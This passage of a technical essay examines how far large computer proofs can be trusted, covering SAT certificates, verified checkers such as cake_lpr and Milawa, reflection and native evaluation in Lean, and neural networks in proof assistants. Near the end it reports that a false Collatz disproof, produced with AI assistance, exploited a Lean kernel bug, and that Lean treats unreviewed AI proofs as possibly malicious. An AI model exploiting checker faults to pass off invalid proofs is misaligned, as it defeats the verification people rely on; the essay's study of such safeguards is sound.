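Heule joined these parts with ordinary Unix tools. After each check, ACL2 printed the formula it had read, and `diff` compared it with the intended one. `cat` collected the clauses that excluded each cube, and ACL2 then checked that these clauses have no solution. As in Flyspeck, the final step, combining the results, happened outside the prover. Heule also left unverified the program that translates the coloring problem into clauses, because it needs only a dozen lines of C.

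He concludes that highly trustworthy systems can now validate any result from a SAT solver, however large. This seems right in principle, but producing and checking the LRAT certificates took about two and a half times as much computing as finding the answer, and someone has to store two petabytes of data for at least as long as the check takes.

### The empty hexagon

*Happy Ending* (Heule and Scheucher, 2024) proves that among any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, some six form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. 29 points are not always enough. The result settled a geometry question that grew out of Esther Klein's work in the 1930s.

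There are infinitely many ways to place 30 points, so translating this problem into clauses takes more mathematics than the Schur problem did. Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues formalized the argument in Lean in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024). They reran the solvers and sent each certificate to `cake_lpr`, a verified checker outside Lean, without storing it. Lean received only the verdict, which they recorded as an axiom.

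### Streaming certificates into Lean

Szeider's tool, `lrat-catcher`, also checks certificates without storing them, but it produces a Lean theorem. The solver writes its certificate into a *pipe*, a channel that passes data from one program to another. The Lean process reads a block of steps, checks them, updates its list of clauses and discards the block. When the process reaches the empty clause, Lean accepts the theorem that the formula has no solution. This theorem depends on a native-evaluation axiom for the run.

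The tool's soundness theorem guarantees that if the checker accepts, the formula has no solution, whatever data came through the pipe. A damaged or malicious stream can only make the check fail. Szeider tested this by cutting a certificate short, inserting garbage and stopping the solver midway, and Lean rejected the proof each time. The reader has to trust Lean's native evaluation and the 171 lines of code that read the pipe.

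A checker needs only the clauses that the solver has not deleted, so its memory use need not grow with the certificate. In one 491 GB certificate, these were never more than 0.2% of all the clauses added. However, Lean's checker stores clauses by number, so deleted clauses leave gaps, and it used 23 GB of memory on this certificate. Closing the gaps periodically cut memory use to 3.67 GB but increased CPU time by 45%.

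Szeider compared several tools on the same certificates. The table gives CPU time in seconds, with a dash where there is no measurement:

| Tool | Produces | 63 MB | 276 MB | 58.7 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lrat_proof`, explicit proof term | theorem | out of memory | – | – |
| Lean, whole file at once | theorem | – | 24.6 | – |
| Lean, streaming | theorem | 3.24 | 13.1 | 3,110 |
| `cake_lpr`, verified | verdict | 1.95 | 8.26 | 2,560 |
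| `lrat_isa`, verified | verdict | 0.14 | 0.72 | – |
| `lrat-check`, unverified | verdict | 0.80 | 2.77 | 631 |

So explicit proof terms already fail at 63 MB, a tiny fraction of the size of the certificates described above. The factor of about 15 mentioned earlier comes from a test in which Lean and `lrat_isa` both read a binary version of the 276 MB certificate, and Lean took 10.8 seconds. On the largest certificate, streaming took only about 20% more CPU time than `cake_lpr`.

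Checking the proof while the solver runs also delays the solver, which has to wait whenever the pipe is full. For the 58.7 GB certificate, the solver alone took 294 minutes, and the solver and checker together took 347 minutes.

### 174 terabytes without a final theorem

Szeider solved the empty hexagon problem again and streamed all 174 terabytes of certificates from 312,418 cubes into Lean. Every certificate passed. He estimates that the checking took about 21% as much CPU time as the solving.

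But he does not claim the final theorem, because an earlier version of the tool used the same name for every cube's incoming stream. Each native-evaluation axiom states that the checker accepted the named stream for a particular cube. In the logic, a name stands for one fixed stream, and no single stream could satisfy all of these axioms. They therefore contradict one another, so any statement could be proved from them. The current version gives each stream its own name, but repairing the hexagon proof would mean solving the whole problem again, since nobody stored the certificates.

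The tool did produce a finished theorem for a *van der Waerden number*. It states that any coloring of the numbers 1 to 312 in two colors contains three equally spaced numbers in the first color or 18 equally spaced numbers in the second, and that some coloring of 1 to 311 contains neither. Tanbir Ahmed had computed this value in 2010, using 13.6 CPU-years. Szeider's version has 909,558 cubes. Its certificates total 25.9 terabytes, and he kept none of them. Nineteen cubes ran past a 24-hour limit, so he split each into 256 smaller ones.

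This proof also closes the gap that Heule left in the Schur proof. The program that translates the problem into clauses is a Lean function, and Lean checked a proof that the theorem about colorings follows if the clauses have no solution. Lean also combined the results for the cubes with the cover, so this step needed no Unix tools. The theorem uses more than 914,000 native-evaluation axioms, but they all depend on the same compiler and runtime.

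| Problem | Certificates | Solving, CPU-hours | Conversion and checking, CPU-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, verified recheck (2016) | 389 TB, GRIT | 12,200, from existing cubes | 83,500 | verdicts |
| Schur number five (2017) | 2.18 PB, compressed LRAT | 123,200 | 316,000 | verdicts |
| Empty hexagon, solved again (2026) | 174 TB, LRAT | not reported | about 21% of solving | no claimed theorem |
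| Van der Waerden number (2026) | 25.9 TB, LRAT | 4,045 | 1,087 | Lean theorem |

Compared with solving, conversion and checking took almost seven times as much computing in the Pythagorean recheck and about a quarter as much for the van der Waerden number. These ratios are only a rough guide because the problems and machines differ. One cause of the improvement is that the solver now writes its own hints. For Schur number five, adding them afterwards took more than half of the 36 CPU-years.

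### What a sceptic has to repeat

A streamed proof leaves a theorem but no certificate, much as Milner's LCF kept theorems and discarded their proofs. A sceptic can read the statement and the list of axioms in the compiled Lean files, but cannot tell from them whether a solver ever ran. A dishonest author could have added the axioms by other means, so the only full check is to solve the problem again.

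Not storing the certificates gives up their main advantage. Rechecking the van der Waerden number could have taken about 1,100 CPU-hours with them, but takes about 5,100 without, or four and a half days on a 48-core machine. A university department could manage that, but not every interested reader could.

Storing the certificates may not help much at the largest sizes. At one gigabit per second, downloading the 2.18 petabytes for Schur number five would take nearly seven months, while solving the problem took less than three days on a cluster. Because their certificates filled 14 terabytes even after compression, Heule, Kullmann and Marek published 68 GB of cubes instead, from which anyone could regenerate the certificates in about 13,000 CPU-hours. Archives also disappear; the link to these cubes no longer worked when Szeider tried it in August 2026.

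A sceptic who solves a problem again has an advantage over one who rechecks a file, because they can choose a different solver, splitting method and checker, and the new certificates do not have to resemble the old ones. But if the new run fails to finish, the sceptic learns nothing about whether the original was right. This is a risk because a poor way of splitting the Pythagorean problem would have taken more than eight times as long. Publishing the cubes reduces this risk and needs little storage.

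A sceptic who has the cubes could also solve a random sample of them instead of the whole problem. This would probably expose a fault that affected many cubes, but one wrong cube is enough to make the theorem false. In the Pythagorean problem for the numbers up to 7,824, a random sample of a thousand cubes would miss the only cube with a solution 99.9% of the time.

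## Can a verified fast checker stand in for a small kernel?

People trust a small kernel because they can read it. A fast checker is usually too long and intricate to check by reading, but its developers can prove it correct in a proof assistant. Users then have to trust the checker's *specification*, which states what it guarantees, and the system that checked the correctness proof, rather than every line of the checker's code. The SAT checkers `cake_lpr` and `lrat_isa` were verified this way, and several groups have tried to verify the kernels of whole provers.

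### How far down a correctness proof can reach

A correctness proof covers one version of a program, which may be the algorithm, the source code, the compiler's intermediate code or the final machine code. The user has to trust whatever turns that version into a running program. *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* (Tan, Heule and Myreen, 2023) lists three steps that were left unproved in earlier verified SAT checkers. A code generator translated the algorithm from the logic into a programming language, someone added code to read files and command-line arguments, and an ordinary compiler produced the machine code.

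Faults at these lower levels can make a checker unsound even if its algorithm is correct. For example, a proof about the algorithm can treat clause numbers as natural numbers of any size, but the machine stores them in 64 bits. A proof about the machine code has to show that these numbers never overflow. Such a proof would have exposed a bug like the one in Lean's 32-bit reference counter.

Developers usually reach the lower levels by *refinement*. They prove a simple abstract version correct, write a more detailed and faster version, and prove that it accepts nothing the first would reject. They repeat this until they have code that a machine can run.

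### cake_lpr, verified down to machine code

`cake_lpr` checks LRAT certificates and an extension called LPR. An LPR step can change several variables at once, as listed in the certificate, whereas a RAT step changes only one. LPR can therefore express some symmetry arguments much more briefly. Tan and colleagues give a 12-line LPR proof that four pigeons do not fit into three holes without sharing. Automatically converting it to LRAT produces a 264-line proof.

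The checker was refined in HOL4 through three versions. The first treats formulas as abstract sets of clauses, and its proof shows that a formula with a valid certificate has no solution. The second is a program that works on lists of integers. The third uses arrays for speed and reads its input from files.

This last version is written in CakeML, a programming language with a formal semantics in HOL4. The CakeML compiler is proved to produce machine code that behaves like the source program. The compiler can run inside HOL4, which gives a theorem about the exact bytes of the finished checker, so the compiler is not part of the trusted code.

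The final theorem assumes that these bytes are in the memory of an x86-64 machine that behaves like CakeML's model, and that the command line and file system are well formed. It then guarantees that

- the program stops without crashing, although it may run out of memory;
- it changes nothing in the file system except by printing to standard output and standard error;
- if it prints `s VERIFIED UNSAT`, its first argument names an existing file, this file parses as a formula, and the formula has no solution.

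"Parses" refers to a particular parsing function, which is therefore part of the specification. Tan and colleagues proved that printing any well-formed formula in the standard file format and parsing the result gives back the same formula, so the parser cannot misread a file laid out exactly as their printer would write it. To check that it reads any other layout correctly, a reader has to study the parser's definition.

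`cake_lpr` can also split one large proof between many machines. Each run prints the range of steps it has checked, with MD5 fingerprints of the formula and the whole proof. A final run compares the fingerprints and confirms that the ranges join up. For example, 0–2, 4–8, 2–4 and 8–12 together cover 0–12. Heule had used `diff` and `cat` to combine the parts of his Schur proof, but here a HOL4 theorem covers the whole set of runs. The theorem assumes that every line of output came from a real run on the right files. The fingerprints help users notice a mix-up, but they cannot stop someone from adding a false line.

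### lrat_isa, verified down to LLVM code

Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* treats the input format more carefully, and its proof stops one level higher. The specification defines which strings represent which formulas, using a grammar of about a dozen lines. Lammich proved that no string represents two different formulas and that his parser follows the grammar.

Lammich used Isabelle to refine the checker to the intermediate code of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. He proved that a function that takes the address and length of a byte array always terminates and leaves the array unchanged. He also proved that if the function returns a nonzero number, the bytes correctly encode a formula with no solution.

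This theorem does not mention files. A small unverified C program loads the formula into the array, supplies the certificate and prints the answer. If it loaded the wrong formula, the theorem would still hold, but it would apply to that formula instead of the intended one. A wrong certificate, however, cannot cause a false answer, because the proof makes no assumption about its contents.

The correctness proof let Lammich leave out tests that a cautious programmer might include. When the checker uses a clause from the hints, all the literals but one should be false, and the remaining one should have no value yet. The checker does not test whether that last literal is already true, which saves a memory lookup in its innermost loop. This is safe because setting a literal to true has no effect if it is already true. The checker also does not test whether a new clause contains both a variable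 and its negation. Such a clause is always true, so adding it does no harm, even though it leads to contradictory assumptions from which the checker might justify anything.

Lammich also limited the total size of the formula and certificate to 2⁶³ literals, which let him prove that the counters cannot overflow. He spent about 40 hours on prototypes in C++ and another 200 on the verified version, which is as fast as `lrat-trim`, a highly optimized unverified checker.

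| | `cake_lpr` | `lrat_isa` |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level of the proof | x86-64 machine code | LLVM intermediate code |
| Meaning of the formula file | a parsing function | a grammar |
| Input and output | a model of system calls, and a thin C wrapper | an unverified C program |
| Compiler to trust | none for the checker itself | LLVM |
| Model to trust | x86-64 instructions | LLVM instructions |
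| Prover that checked the proof | HOL4 | Isabelle |

In both cases, the user also has to trust the operating system and the processor.

### Why a logic cannot vouch for itself

Boolean formulas have a simple meaning that HOL4 and Isabelle can define. A kernel for a whole logic is harder to verify. If we prove that it accepts only true statements, we have also proved that it never accepts 0 = 1, so its logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

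The proof therefore needs a stronger logic or an extra assumption. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes two such proofs that Harrison did for HOL Light. In one, he used an additional axiom to prove that ordinary higher-order logic is consistent, and in the other, he used ordinary higher-order logic to prove that a version with one axiom removed is consistent.

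Another option is to prove only that a kernel follows the rules of its logic, without proving that the rules themselves are consistent. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a system from proving this. Such a proof is still useful because many soundness bugs are programming errors in the kernel rather than flaws in the logic.

### Milawa

Milawa is a prover with a logic similar to that of the Boyer-Moore prover. It starts with a simple proof checker and replaces it with more powerful ones. Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the current one must accept a proof that every formula the new checker accepts is provable by the original rules.

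For example, turning "A or B" into "B or A" takes two steps under the original rules. We first introduce "not A, or A", then combine it with "A or B". The second checker accepts the whole change as one step. The last of the 11 checkers accepts a series of tactics as a single step.

Davis and Myreen show how much the higher-level checkers save on one proof. At level 2, the proof fills 8.3 billion memory cells and takes 31,451 seconds to check, while at level 11 it fills 27 million and takes 163 seconds. They could not build the level 1 version, even with 25 GB of memory. The proofs that justify the successive checkers contain 13,563 theorems and fill 8.4 GB.

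Milawa depends on a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp, which contains its first checker and the program around it. Davis and Myreen used HOL4 to prove that the logic is sound, that the kernel follows it, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system they built for the purpose, runs the kernel correctly. Jitawa consists of 8,200 verified machine instructions and a small unverified wrapper. The final theorem states that, for any input, Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or reports only true formulas, even if it installs new checkers. HOL4 can prove this without additional axioms because its logic is stronger than Milawa's.

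The work took about four person-years. It uncovered no soundness bug, but it revealed two minor errors that careful readers of the kernel had missed. One let Milawa accept definitions with badly formed parameter lists. Both errors had also appeared in Davis's dissertation, so a short program that many people have read can still contain mistakes.

Working through all 11 of Milawa's checkers takes five days on Jitawa, its verified Lisp runtime, about eight times as long as on an ordinary Lisp system. Jitawa also cannot save its state, so each new session has to start over. Kookamara, the website of Milawa's author, offers the prover as part of the ACL2 library, but Milawa remains more a demonstration than a tool for large projects.

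### Candle

Candle is a clone of HOL Light that runs the CakeML compiler inside each session. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar report a proof that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof covers the program's machine code. They carried it out in HOL4, which has essentially the same logic as Candle, so they had to assume that there is a universe of sets large enough to give higher-order logic its usual meaning.

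In *Steps towards Verified Implementations of HOL Light*, Myreen, Owens and Kumar had already verified each function of HOL Light's kernel, but they had yet to show that the language's module system stops other code from creating theorems. Candle's theorem includes that guarantee, so proof scripts cannot bypass the kernel in the way that worried Adams in HOL Light.

Like HOL Light, Candle calculates by inference, except when it uses its compute primitive, and it accepts the same variant of OCaml syntax. CakeML's list of papers on Candle includes two from 2025, so the project has continued well beyond the first version. Using Candle for Flyspeck would still require adapting Flyspeck's scripts and running the nonlinear inequalities again.

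### Coq, Isabelle and Lean

The MetaCoq project, now called MetaRocq, defines the core of Coq's logic inside Coq and includes a type checker with a proof that it follows the typing rules. The proof makes one large assumption, that every reduction terminates. Without it, the checker might run forever, because it compares two terms by reducing both. Termination also implies consistency, because a proof of a false statement would reduce to a fully simplified one, and the rules allow no such proof. Coq cannot prove its own logic consistent, so the project has to assume termination.

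MetaCoq's checker leaves out parts of the real kernel, including the module system. It also reduces terms with an ordinary evaluator, so its correctness proof doesn't cover `vm_compute` or `native_compute`. It is therefore a good check on the core rules but slow for proofs like the Four Color Theorem. The verification work also exposed a bug in Coq's own checker, which rejected some terms it should have accepted, and the Coq developers fixed it.

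In 2021 Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf published a verified checker for proof terms, which Isabelle can record alongside theorems. They proved that every proof the checker accepts follows Isabelle's basic rules of inference. This result doesn't cover consistency, so they could prove it in Isabelle itself without an extra axiom. To run the checker, users have to trust Isabelle's code generator and an ML compiler, and recording every step takes far more memory than an ordinary Isabelle session. The checker is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, whose maintainers keep its entries working with new versions of Isabelle.

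For Lean, the proof is less complete. The work began in 2019, when Carneiro proved on paper that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent after adding any finite number of very large infinite sets (Broekhoff, 2025, *Don't trust, verify*). Lean 4 then added new kinds of recursive types and a new equality rule for records, so the 2019 proof no longer applies directly.

Carneiro's lean4lean is a complete checker for Lean 4, written in Lean. It takes 20% to 50% longer than the official C++ kernel and can check the whole mathematical library. Because it is a Lean program, users can state and prove theorems about it in Lean, but in early 2025 Broekhoff still counted its soundness proof as future work. Such a proof could only show that whatever lean4lean accepts follows from the rules, because Lean's definitional equality is undecidable and no checker can always recognize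 it. Even without a finished proof, lean4lean was one of Lean's independent kernels in mid-2026.

### Is the argument circular?

HOL4's kernel checked the checker's correctness proof, so a sceptic who does not trust kernels may object that the proof gives no reason to trust the checker.

Verifying a checker with itself alone would be circular, because a faulty checker might accept an invalid proof of its own correctness. None of the finished proofs above relies only on such a self-check. Milawa's first checker verified the second, the second verified the third, and HOL4, an LCF prover with a small kernel, verified the kernel that contains the first. Trust therefore still rests on a small kernel, as it would without the fast checker.

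With a verified fast checker, the small kernel checks the checker's correctness proof instead of the certificates. HOL4 checked a long proof that `cake_lpr` is correct, and `cake_lpr` can then check terabytes of certificates, which HOL4 could not do by inference. HOL4 only has to check the correctness proof once, so it does not matter much if this takes a long time.

A sceptic can also repeat the check in another prover. Davis and Myreen warned in 2015 that tools for moving proofs between HOL provers struggled with very large developments, but Adams's replay of Flyspeck's main text shows that size alone need not prevent such a transfer. A bug in HOL4 would do harm only if the checker also had a bug, because a correct checker would still give the right verdicts even if HOL4 had accepted a faulty proof about it.

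The specification is a bigger concern, because repeating the proof does not test it. Davis and Myreen admit that their model of the processor may contain mistakes. They adapted it from a 32-bit model that had been tested extensively on real hardware, but they tested the 64-bit version less. The operating system might not behave as they assumed, and their definition of a true formula could be wrong. They reply that a small checker also depends on hardware, an operating system, a compiler and somebody's understanding of the logic.

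A kernel of 400 lines is easier to read than a kernel's specification combined with models of a processor and a file system, so a verified checker may mean more reading for someone who wants to inspect everything personally. It is most useful to someone willing to rely on models that many projects share, as CakeML's users do.

Preparing a verified fast checker can soon save more time than it takes. The example proof in Milawa takes almost nine hours less at level 11 than at level 2, so 14 proofs of that size would make up for the five days of preparation if they all ran in one session. But every change to a verified checker requires a change to its proof. A SAT format stays the same for years, so Lammich's checker, which took 240 hours of work, can check a great many certificates. Lean's kernel, however, changed so much between versions 3 and 4 that its consistency proof no longer applied.

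## Does computational reflection weaken the small-kernel standard of trust?

A proof meets the de Bruijn criterion if it can be checked by a program short enough to inspect or rewrite. A reflective proof consists of a short proof term and a computation that may run for hours. People disagree about whether such proofs meet the criterion, partly because a prover can run the computation in several ways that require different amounts of trust.

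### The case that it does

Pollack wants a small checker because he thinks belief requires a personal experience of understanding. A long formal proof is too big to understand, so he wants the reader to understand a simple checker instead and let it check the proof. He insists that this be feasible, and cares only about derivations that somebody has actually checked.

Reflection makes it harder for readers to check a proof with a kernel they wrote themselves. By the earlier estimate, a reader who wrote a kernel with a plain evaluator would need roughly three weeks to check the Busy Beaver proof. To go faster, the reader would also have to write a bytecode compiler or trust someone else's. Few people write a kernel, and fewer will write one with a fast evaluator.

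A second kernel may also need to test equality the same way as the first to check a proof in practice, even if both kernels are correct. Let f be the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no computer could store f(100). Suppose a proof depends on f(100) and f(50 + 50) being definitionally equal. A kernel that compares the arguments first finishes after about 50 steps, but one that evaluates both sides first never finishes.

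Pollack's remedy is to store the path by which the first checker found the two sides equal, so that the second checker only has to follow it. In the Ackermann example, the path is little more than an instruction to compare the arguments. For a long calculation, however, it has an entry for every step, which brings back the long proof that reflection was supposed to replace. Pollack warns that such annotations may be too large. In *Proofs by computation*, Mitra (2025) asked for a similar Lean tactic that builds a proof of the result while the compiled code runs. The size of that proof would also be a problem.

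Primitives also raise the minimum size of an independent checker. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), Lean's developers originally advertised its simple foundations and multiple external checkers, but later extended the kernel for speed, for example with arithmetic on large numbers. A Lean proof can now multiply two 50-digit numbers in one step, whereas a kernel with only the unary definition would have to write at least 10⁹⁸ successor symbols. The independent checker nanoda therefore has its own extension for natural numbers. The settings for Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, turn this extension on (Hanson, *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow Lean.trustCompiler?*, 2026).

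Another complaint is that nobody can follow the steps. Pollack notes that Hilbert and Wittgenstein both required a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can take it in. He discusses Clement Lam's proof that no finite projective plane of order 10 exists, which took thousands of hours on a supercomputer. Lam called his result only nearly certain. Pollack replies that no knowledge is absolutely certain, and that the real difficulty is that readers cannot apply their own intuition to such an argument.

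### The reply

Barendregt and Wiedijk defend computation in the kernel on the ground that its basic steps are simple. They give combinatory logic as an example, which has only two rules:

- Kxy = x
- Sxyz = xz(yz)

K discards its second argument, and S gives its third argument to both of the others. For example, SKK returns its argument, because SKKx = Kx(Kx) = x. Every computable function can be built from K and S, so a tiny evaluator can perform any computation, given enough time.

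But Pollack's standard requires a check that someone can actually carry out, so whether a reflective proof meets it depends on how much the proof computes. Coq 7.3.1 checked the Four Color proof in three days with its plain evaluator, and a determined sceptic could repeat that. Three weeks for the Busy Beaver proof is still feasible, but a plain evaluator is far too slow for the largest SAT certificates.

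The complaint about surveyability applies equally to proofs without reflection. The main text of Flyspeck takes 1.3 billion primitive steps in HOL Light, too many for anyone to read. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, argues that some formal proofs are surveyable, citing Mizar and Isabelle's Isar language, which were designed for legibility. In a mailing-list discussion with Makarius (2016) and others, Adams objected that readable scripts do not help where a single line hides a highly automated step, as in much of Flyspeck. Reflection can help more in such places, because a reader can study the checking function and the statement of its soundness theorem.

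Reflection also lets the reader stop trusting programs written for a single theorem. In 1997, three years before Gonthier started his proof of the Four Color Theorem, Pollack described how this might work for that theorem. One would prove that a program correctly tests numbers for certain properties, prove that the theorem follows if every number in a particular finite set passes, and then run the program on that set inside type theory. Gonthier's proof follows much the same plan.

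Pollack calls reflection "much harder to believe" when a system adds a special reflection rule to the logic. The reflective proofs in Coq and Lean need no such rule as long as the kernel does the computing.

### Three ways to run the same check

A user who has proved a checking function `check` sound must still show that `check(a) = true` for a particular `a`. The kernel can evaluate `check(a)` by the ordinary rules of the logic, as Coq 7.3.1 did for Gonthier and as Lean does for `decide`. This adds no trusted code, and any other kernel for the same logic can repeat the evaluation from the stored proof. Reflection of this kind meets the de Bruijn criterion if the evaluation is fast enough to be practical.

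The kernel can also use a fast built-in evaluator, such as `vm_compute`. Relying on its result means trusting more code, but the proof still depends only on the two sides being definitionally equal, so a slower kernel can recheck it. The same is true of `native_compute`, whose result Rocq also treats as definitional equality. In these cases, the small-kernel standard is weaker only in practice, for readers who cannot wait for the slow check.

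With Lean's `native_decide` or Isabelle's code generator, compiled code outside the kernel finds the answer, and the prover accepts it without deriving it. The objection is strongest here because the small kernel has not checked the computation. Given enough time, a user could often still evaluate check(a) in the kernel later. In Szeider's streaming mode, however, the kernel could not evaluate the check even with unlimited time, because the certificate enters the logic as a constant whose definition the kernel cannot unfold, and the data exist only in the pipe.

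### How provers record the difference

| Method | Record on the theorem | How to repeat the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq, `vm_compute` or `native_compute` | none | from the stored proof, with any Rocq evaluator |
| Isabelle, code generator | oracle tag | run the code again |
| Lean, `decide` | none | from the stored proof, with another Lean kernel |
| Lean up to 4.28, `native_decide` | general axioms about compiled evaluation | with Lean's compiler |
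| Lean since 4.29, `native_decide` | one axiom per computation | with Lean's compiler |

Szeider writes that Rocq leaves trust in `native_compute` implicit. This is consistent, since the computation adds no assumption to the logic, but it hides the reliance on the OCaml compiler.

Lean used to record native evaluation with a general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. The kernel called the compiled code, and the list of axioms looked the same whatever that code had computed. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, complained that this axiom covered an open-ended set of compiler extensions, so it was useful only for checking that a proof did *not* depend on it. Henrik Böving, a developer of `bv_decide`, answered that this tactic uses only replacements from Lean's own library, which people can review. Carneiro replied that a later reader could not tell whether the axiom came from `bv_decide`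 or from something less reliable.

Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced the new method in February, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) lists it in the release of 27 March. The tactic now runs the computation itself and adds an axiom for that one result. In Breitner's example, the general axioms disappeared from the list, and a new one took their place:

`bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`

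The axiom's name includes the names of the theorem and the tactic, and clicking it takes the user to the place in the proof that added the axiom. Users can so see how many native computations a theorem depends on, where they are and what each one is supposed to have shown. With this change, the kernel also no longer has to call compiled code, and the developers plan to remove the old mechanism.

The axiom does not show whether a library had replaced one of the functions with faster code. It also does not prove that the program ever ran, as with Szeider's streamed proofs.

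Szeider's van der Waerden theorem uses more than 914,000 of these axioms, but he argues that a million of them rest on the same trusted code as one, namely Lean's compiler and runtime. He could have reduced the number by combining many evaluations into one, but considered this cosmetic. He is right about the code, but the number of runs still matters for random faults. If a hardware error gave a wrong answer in one run out of a billion (an invented rate), the chance of at least one wrong answer in 914,000 runs would be about 0.1%. His hexagon computation also showed that axioms can contradict one another even when every run works as intended.

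### What external checkers can replay

External checkers cannot repeat native computations because they do not have Lean's compiler. A participant in Hanson's discussion pointed out that in nanoda, `Lean.trustCompiler`, one of the old general axioms, was only an assertion that "true" is true.

Adding native evaluation to an external checker would be a large project. In the discussion started by Voss and colleagues, Carneiro said that to support it in lean4lean he would have to formalize Lean's intermediate code and much of the compiler. Some of the information he would need is missing from the compiled files, because Lean derives both the kernel's version of a function and the compiled version from the same earlier definition, which it does not store.

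Since version 4.29.0, an external checker should at least be able to confirm that the theorem follows from the native axioms, though it does not check the axioms themselves.

The prediction that few checkers will exist has not held up in Lean for proofs without native evaluation. Breitner (2026), in *Kernel Arena Update*, counted five checkers in February, three of them complete. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* now lists at least nine checkers besides the official kernel that accept all of Mathlib. Nanoda checks the library in 16.0 minutes, compared with 33.7 for the official kernel and 40.3 for lean4lean.

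These checkers are not all independent. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. Mathlib is also an easy test of computing speed. If the official kernel can check the whole library in about half an hour, no single proof in it can contain hours of calculation. Some tests in the arena already need deeper recursion than nanoda's 16 MB limit on stack memory allowed, so the organizers raised the limit to 256 MB, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*.

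### Where users draw the line

Mathlib does not allow `native_decide`, but in May 2025 its automated checks did not enforce the ban. In *Linter for native_decide*, Rothgang (2025) proposed a linter, a program that searches the source text for forbidden patterns. Others preferred to check the axioms of every theorem, since a text search might miss some ways of writing the tactic. Kyle Miller thought a linter was still worth having because it could respond quickly and explain the rule.

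By January 2026, nanoda was checking Mathlib every day against a short list of permitted axioms. `Lean.ofReduceBool` was not on the list, so a proof by `native_decide` would have been detected. `Lean.trustCompiler` was on the list, but only because two definitions in Lean's basic library refer to it.

This rule seems to have little effect on Mathlib. In the May 2025 discussion, Carneiro said that neither Mathlib nor Batteries, another widely used Lean library, used `bv_decide`. He also suspected that the kernel could handle small certificates without native evaluation. Böving disagreed. The tactic has to translate a problem into a circuit before it can check a certificate, and he had seen research and industrial problems whose circuits had up to millions of nodes. The rule would make many of these proofs impossible.

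Lean's reference manual bases its advice on the author's intentions. A proof attempt is *honest* if its author is trying to produce a valid proof, even if the proof or its tactics contain bugs. It is *malicious* if its code goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit a fault. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. It describes four checks, each of which catches more than the one before:

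1. The editor's double check marks show that the kernel has accepted the theorem. They catch incomplete proofs of this theorem and honest bugs in tactics.
2. The command `#print axioms` also reveals gaps in earlier theorems and any added axioms.
3. A program called lean4checker replays the stored proofs through the kernel. It catches code that slipped a theorem into Lean's memory without a check, but a specially crafted file can still deceive it.
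4. Comparator, the sandbox tool described earlier, also compares the theorem's statement with one that the user wrote separately. The manual recommends it for high-risk cases such as proof competitions with large rewards and "unaligned AI".

A proof that uses native evaluation, even through `bv_decide`, fails the strictest check. Comparator rejects any theorem that depends on an axiom outside a permitted list, according to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Every native computation now creates an axiom with a new name, so a list of only Lean's three standard axioms excludes all of them.

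Comparator's additional check with nanoda is optional, but skipping it is risky. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes for version 4.33.0, some of the kernel bugs fixed in that release also affected comparator unless the user had turned on an external checker. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited one such bug. Kumar produced it with AI assistance, according to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*.

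Anyone who follows this advice for an unreviewed AI-generated proof cannot use native evaluation. The kernel must carry out all of the proof's computation, and so must every external checker the user relies on.

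## Can a neural network be run inside a proof assistant?

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of *layers*. In the simplest kind of layer, each *neuron* multiplies the incoming numbers by its *weights*, adds up the products and a constant called the *bias*, and applies an *activation function* to the sum. A common activation function is *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which are the network's *parameters*.

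A proof assistant can run a network if the user supplies the parameters as data, a definition of each layer, a number system and an evaluator. The number system is the hardest to choose. Real numbers suit proofs, but they can have infinitely many digits, and no program can always decide whether one is negative, a test ReLU requires. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results.

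### Weights and layers as definitions

*Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2025) describes an Isabelle library that imports networks from TensorFlow.js, a machine-learning framework. Its import example has two weights and a bias, which TensorFlow.js stores as 32-bit floats. Isabelle reads them as real numbers, the first as −4.7318925857543945. The nearest 32-bit float is exactly −4.73189258575439453125, so a theorem about the imported network concerns weights very slightly different from the stored ones. The difference is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, too small to matter in most proofs, but the weights should be imported as fractions when a proof needs their exact values.

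The library defines a network in several ways, including as a graph of neurons, as in textbooks, and as a sequence of layers. The layer definition has a list version for running networks and a matrix version for proving general theorems. Isabelle checked proofs that the two versions agree, so a user can compute with the first and reason about the second. Isabelle can evaluate definitions with its simplifier, which adds no trusted code, or with its code generator, which does.

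*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a Lean 4 framework, instead represents a list of n numbers as a function that returns the number at each position. This simplifies proofs but can make evaluation very slow, because each lookup in a layer's output may repeat the calculation behind it, including all the earlier layers. With three layers of 100 neurons, this could take 100 million multiplications instead of 30,000. TorchLean therefore has an operation that computes all the entries once and stores them in an array.

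### A two-neuron layer in exact fractions

A kernel can compute exactly with fractions. Take a layer with inputs x₁ and x₂ and the sums

- z₁ = (3/4)x₁ − (1/2)x₂ + 1/4
- z₂ = (3/4)x₁ − (5/4)x₂ − 1/2

The outputs are h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂). For the inputs 3/4 and 1/4, the sums are

- z₁ = 9/16 − 2/16 + 4/16 = 11/16
- z₂ = 9/16 − 5/16 − 8/16 = −1/4

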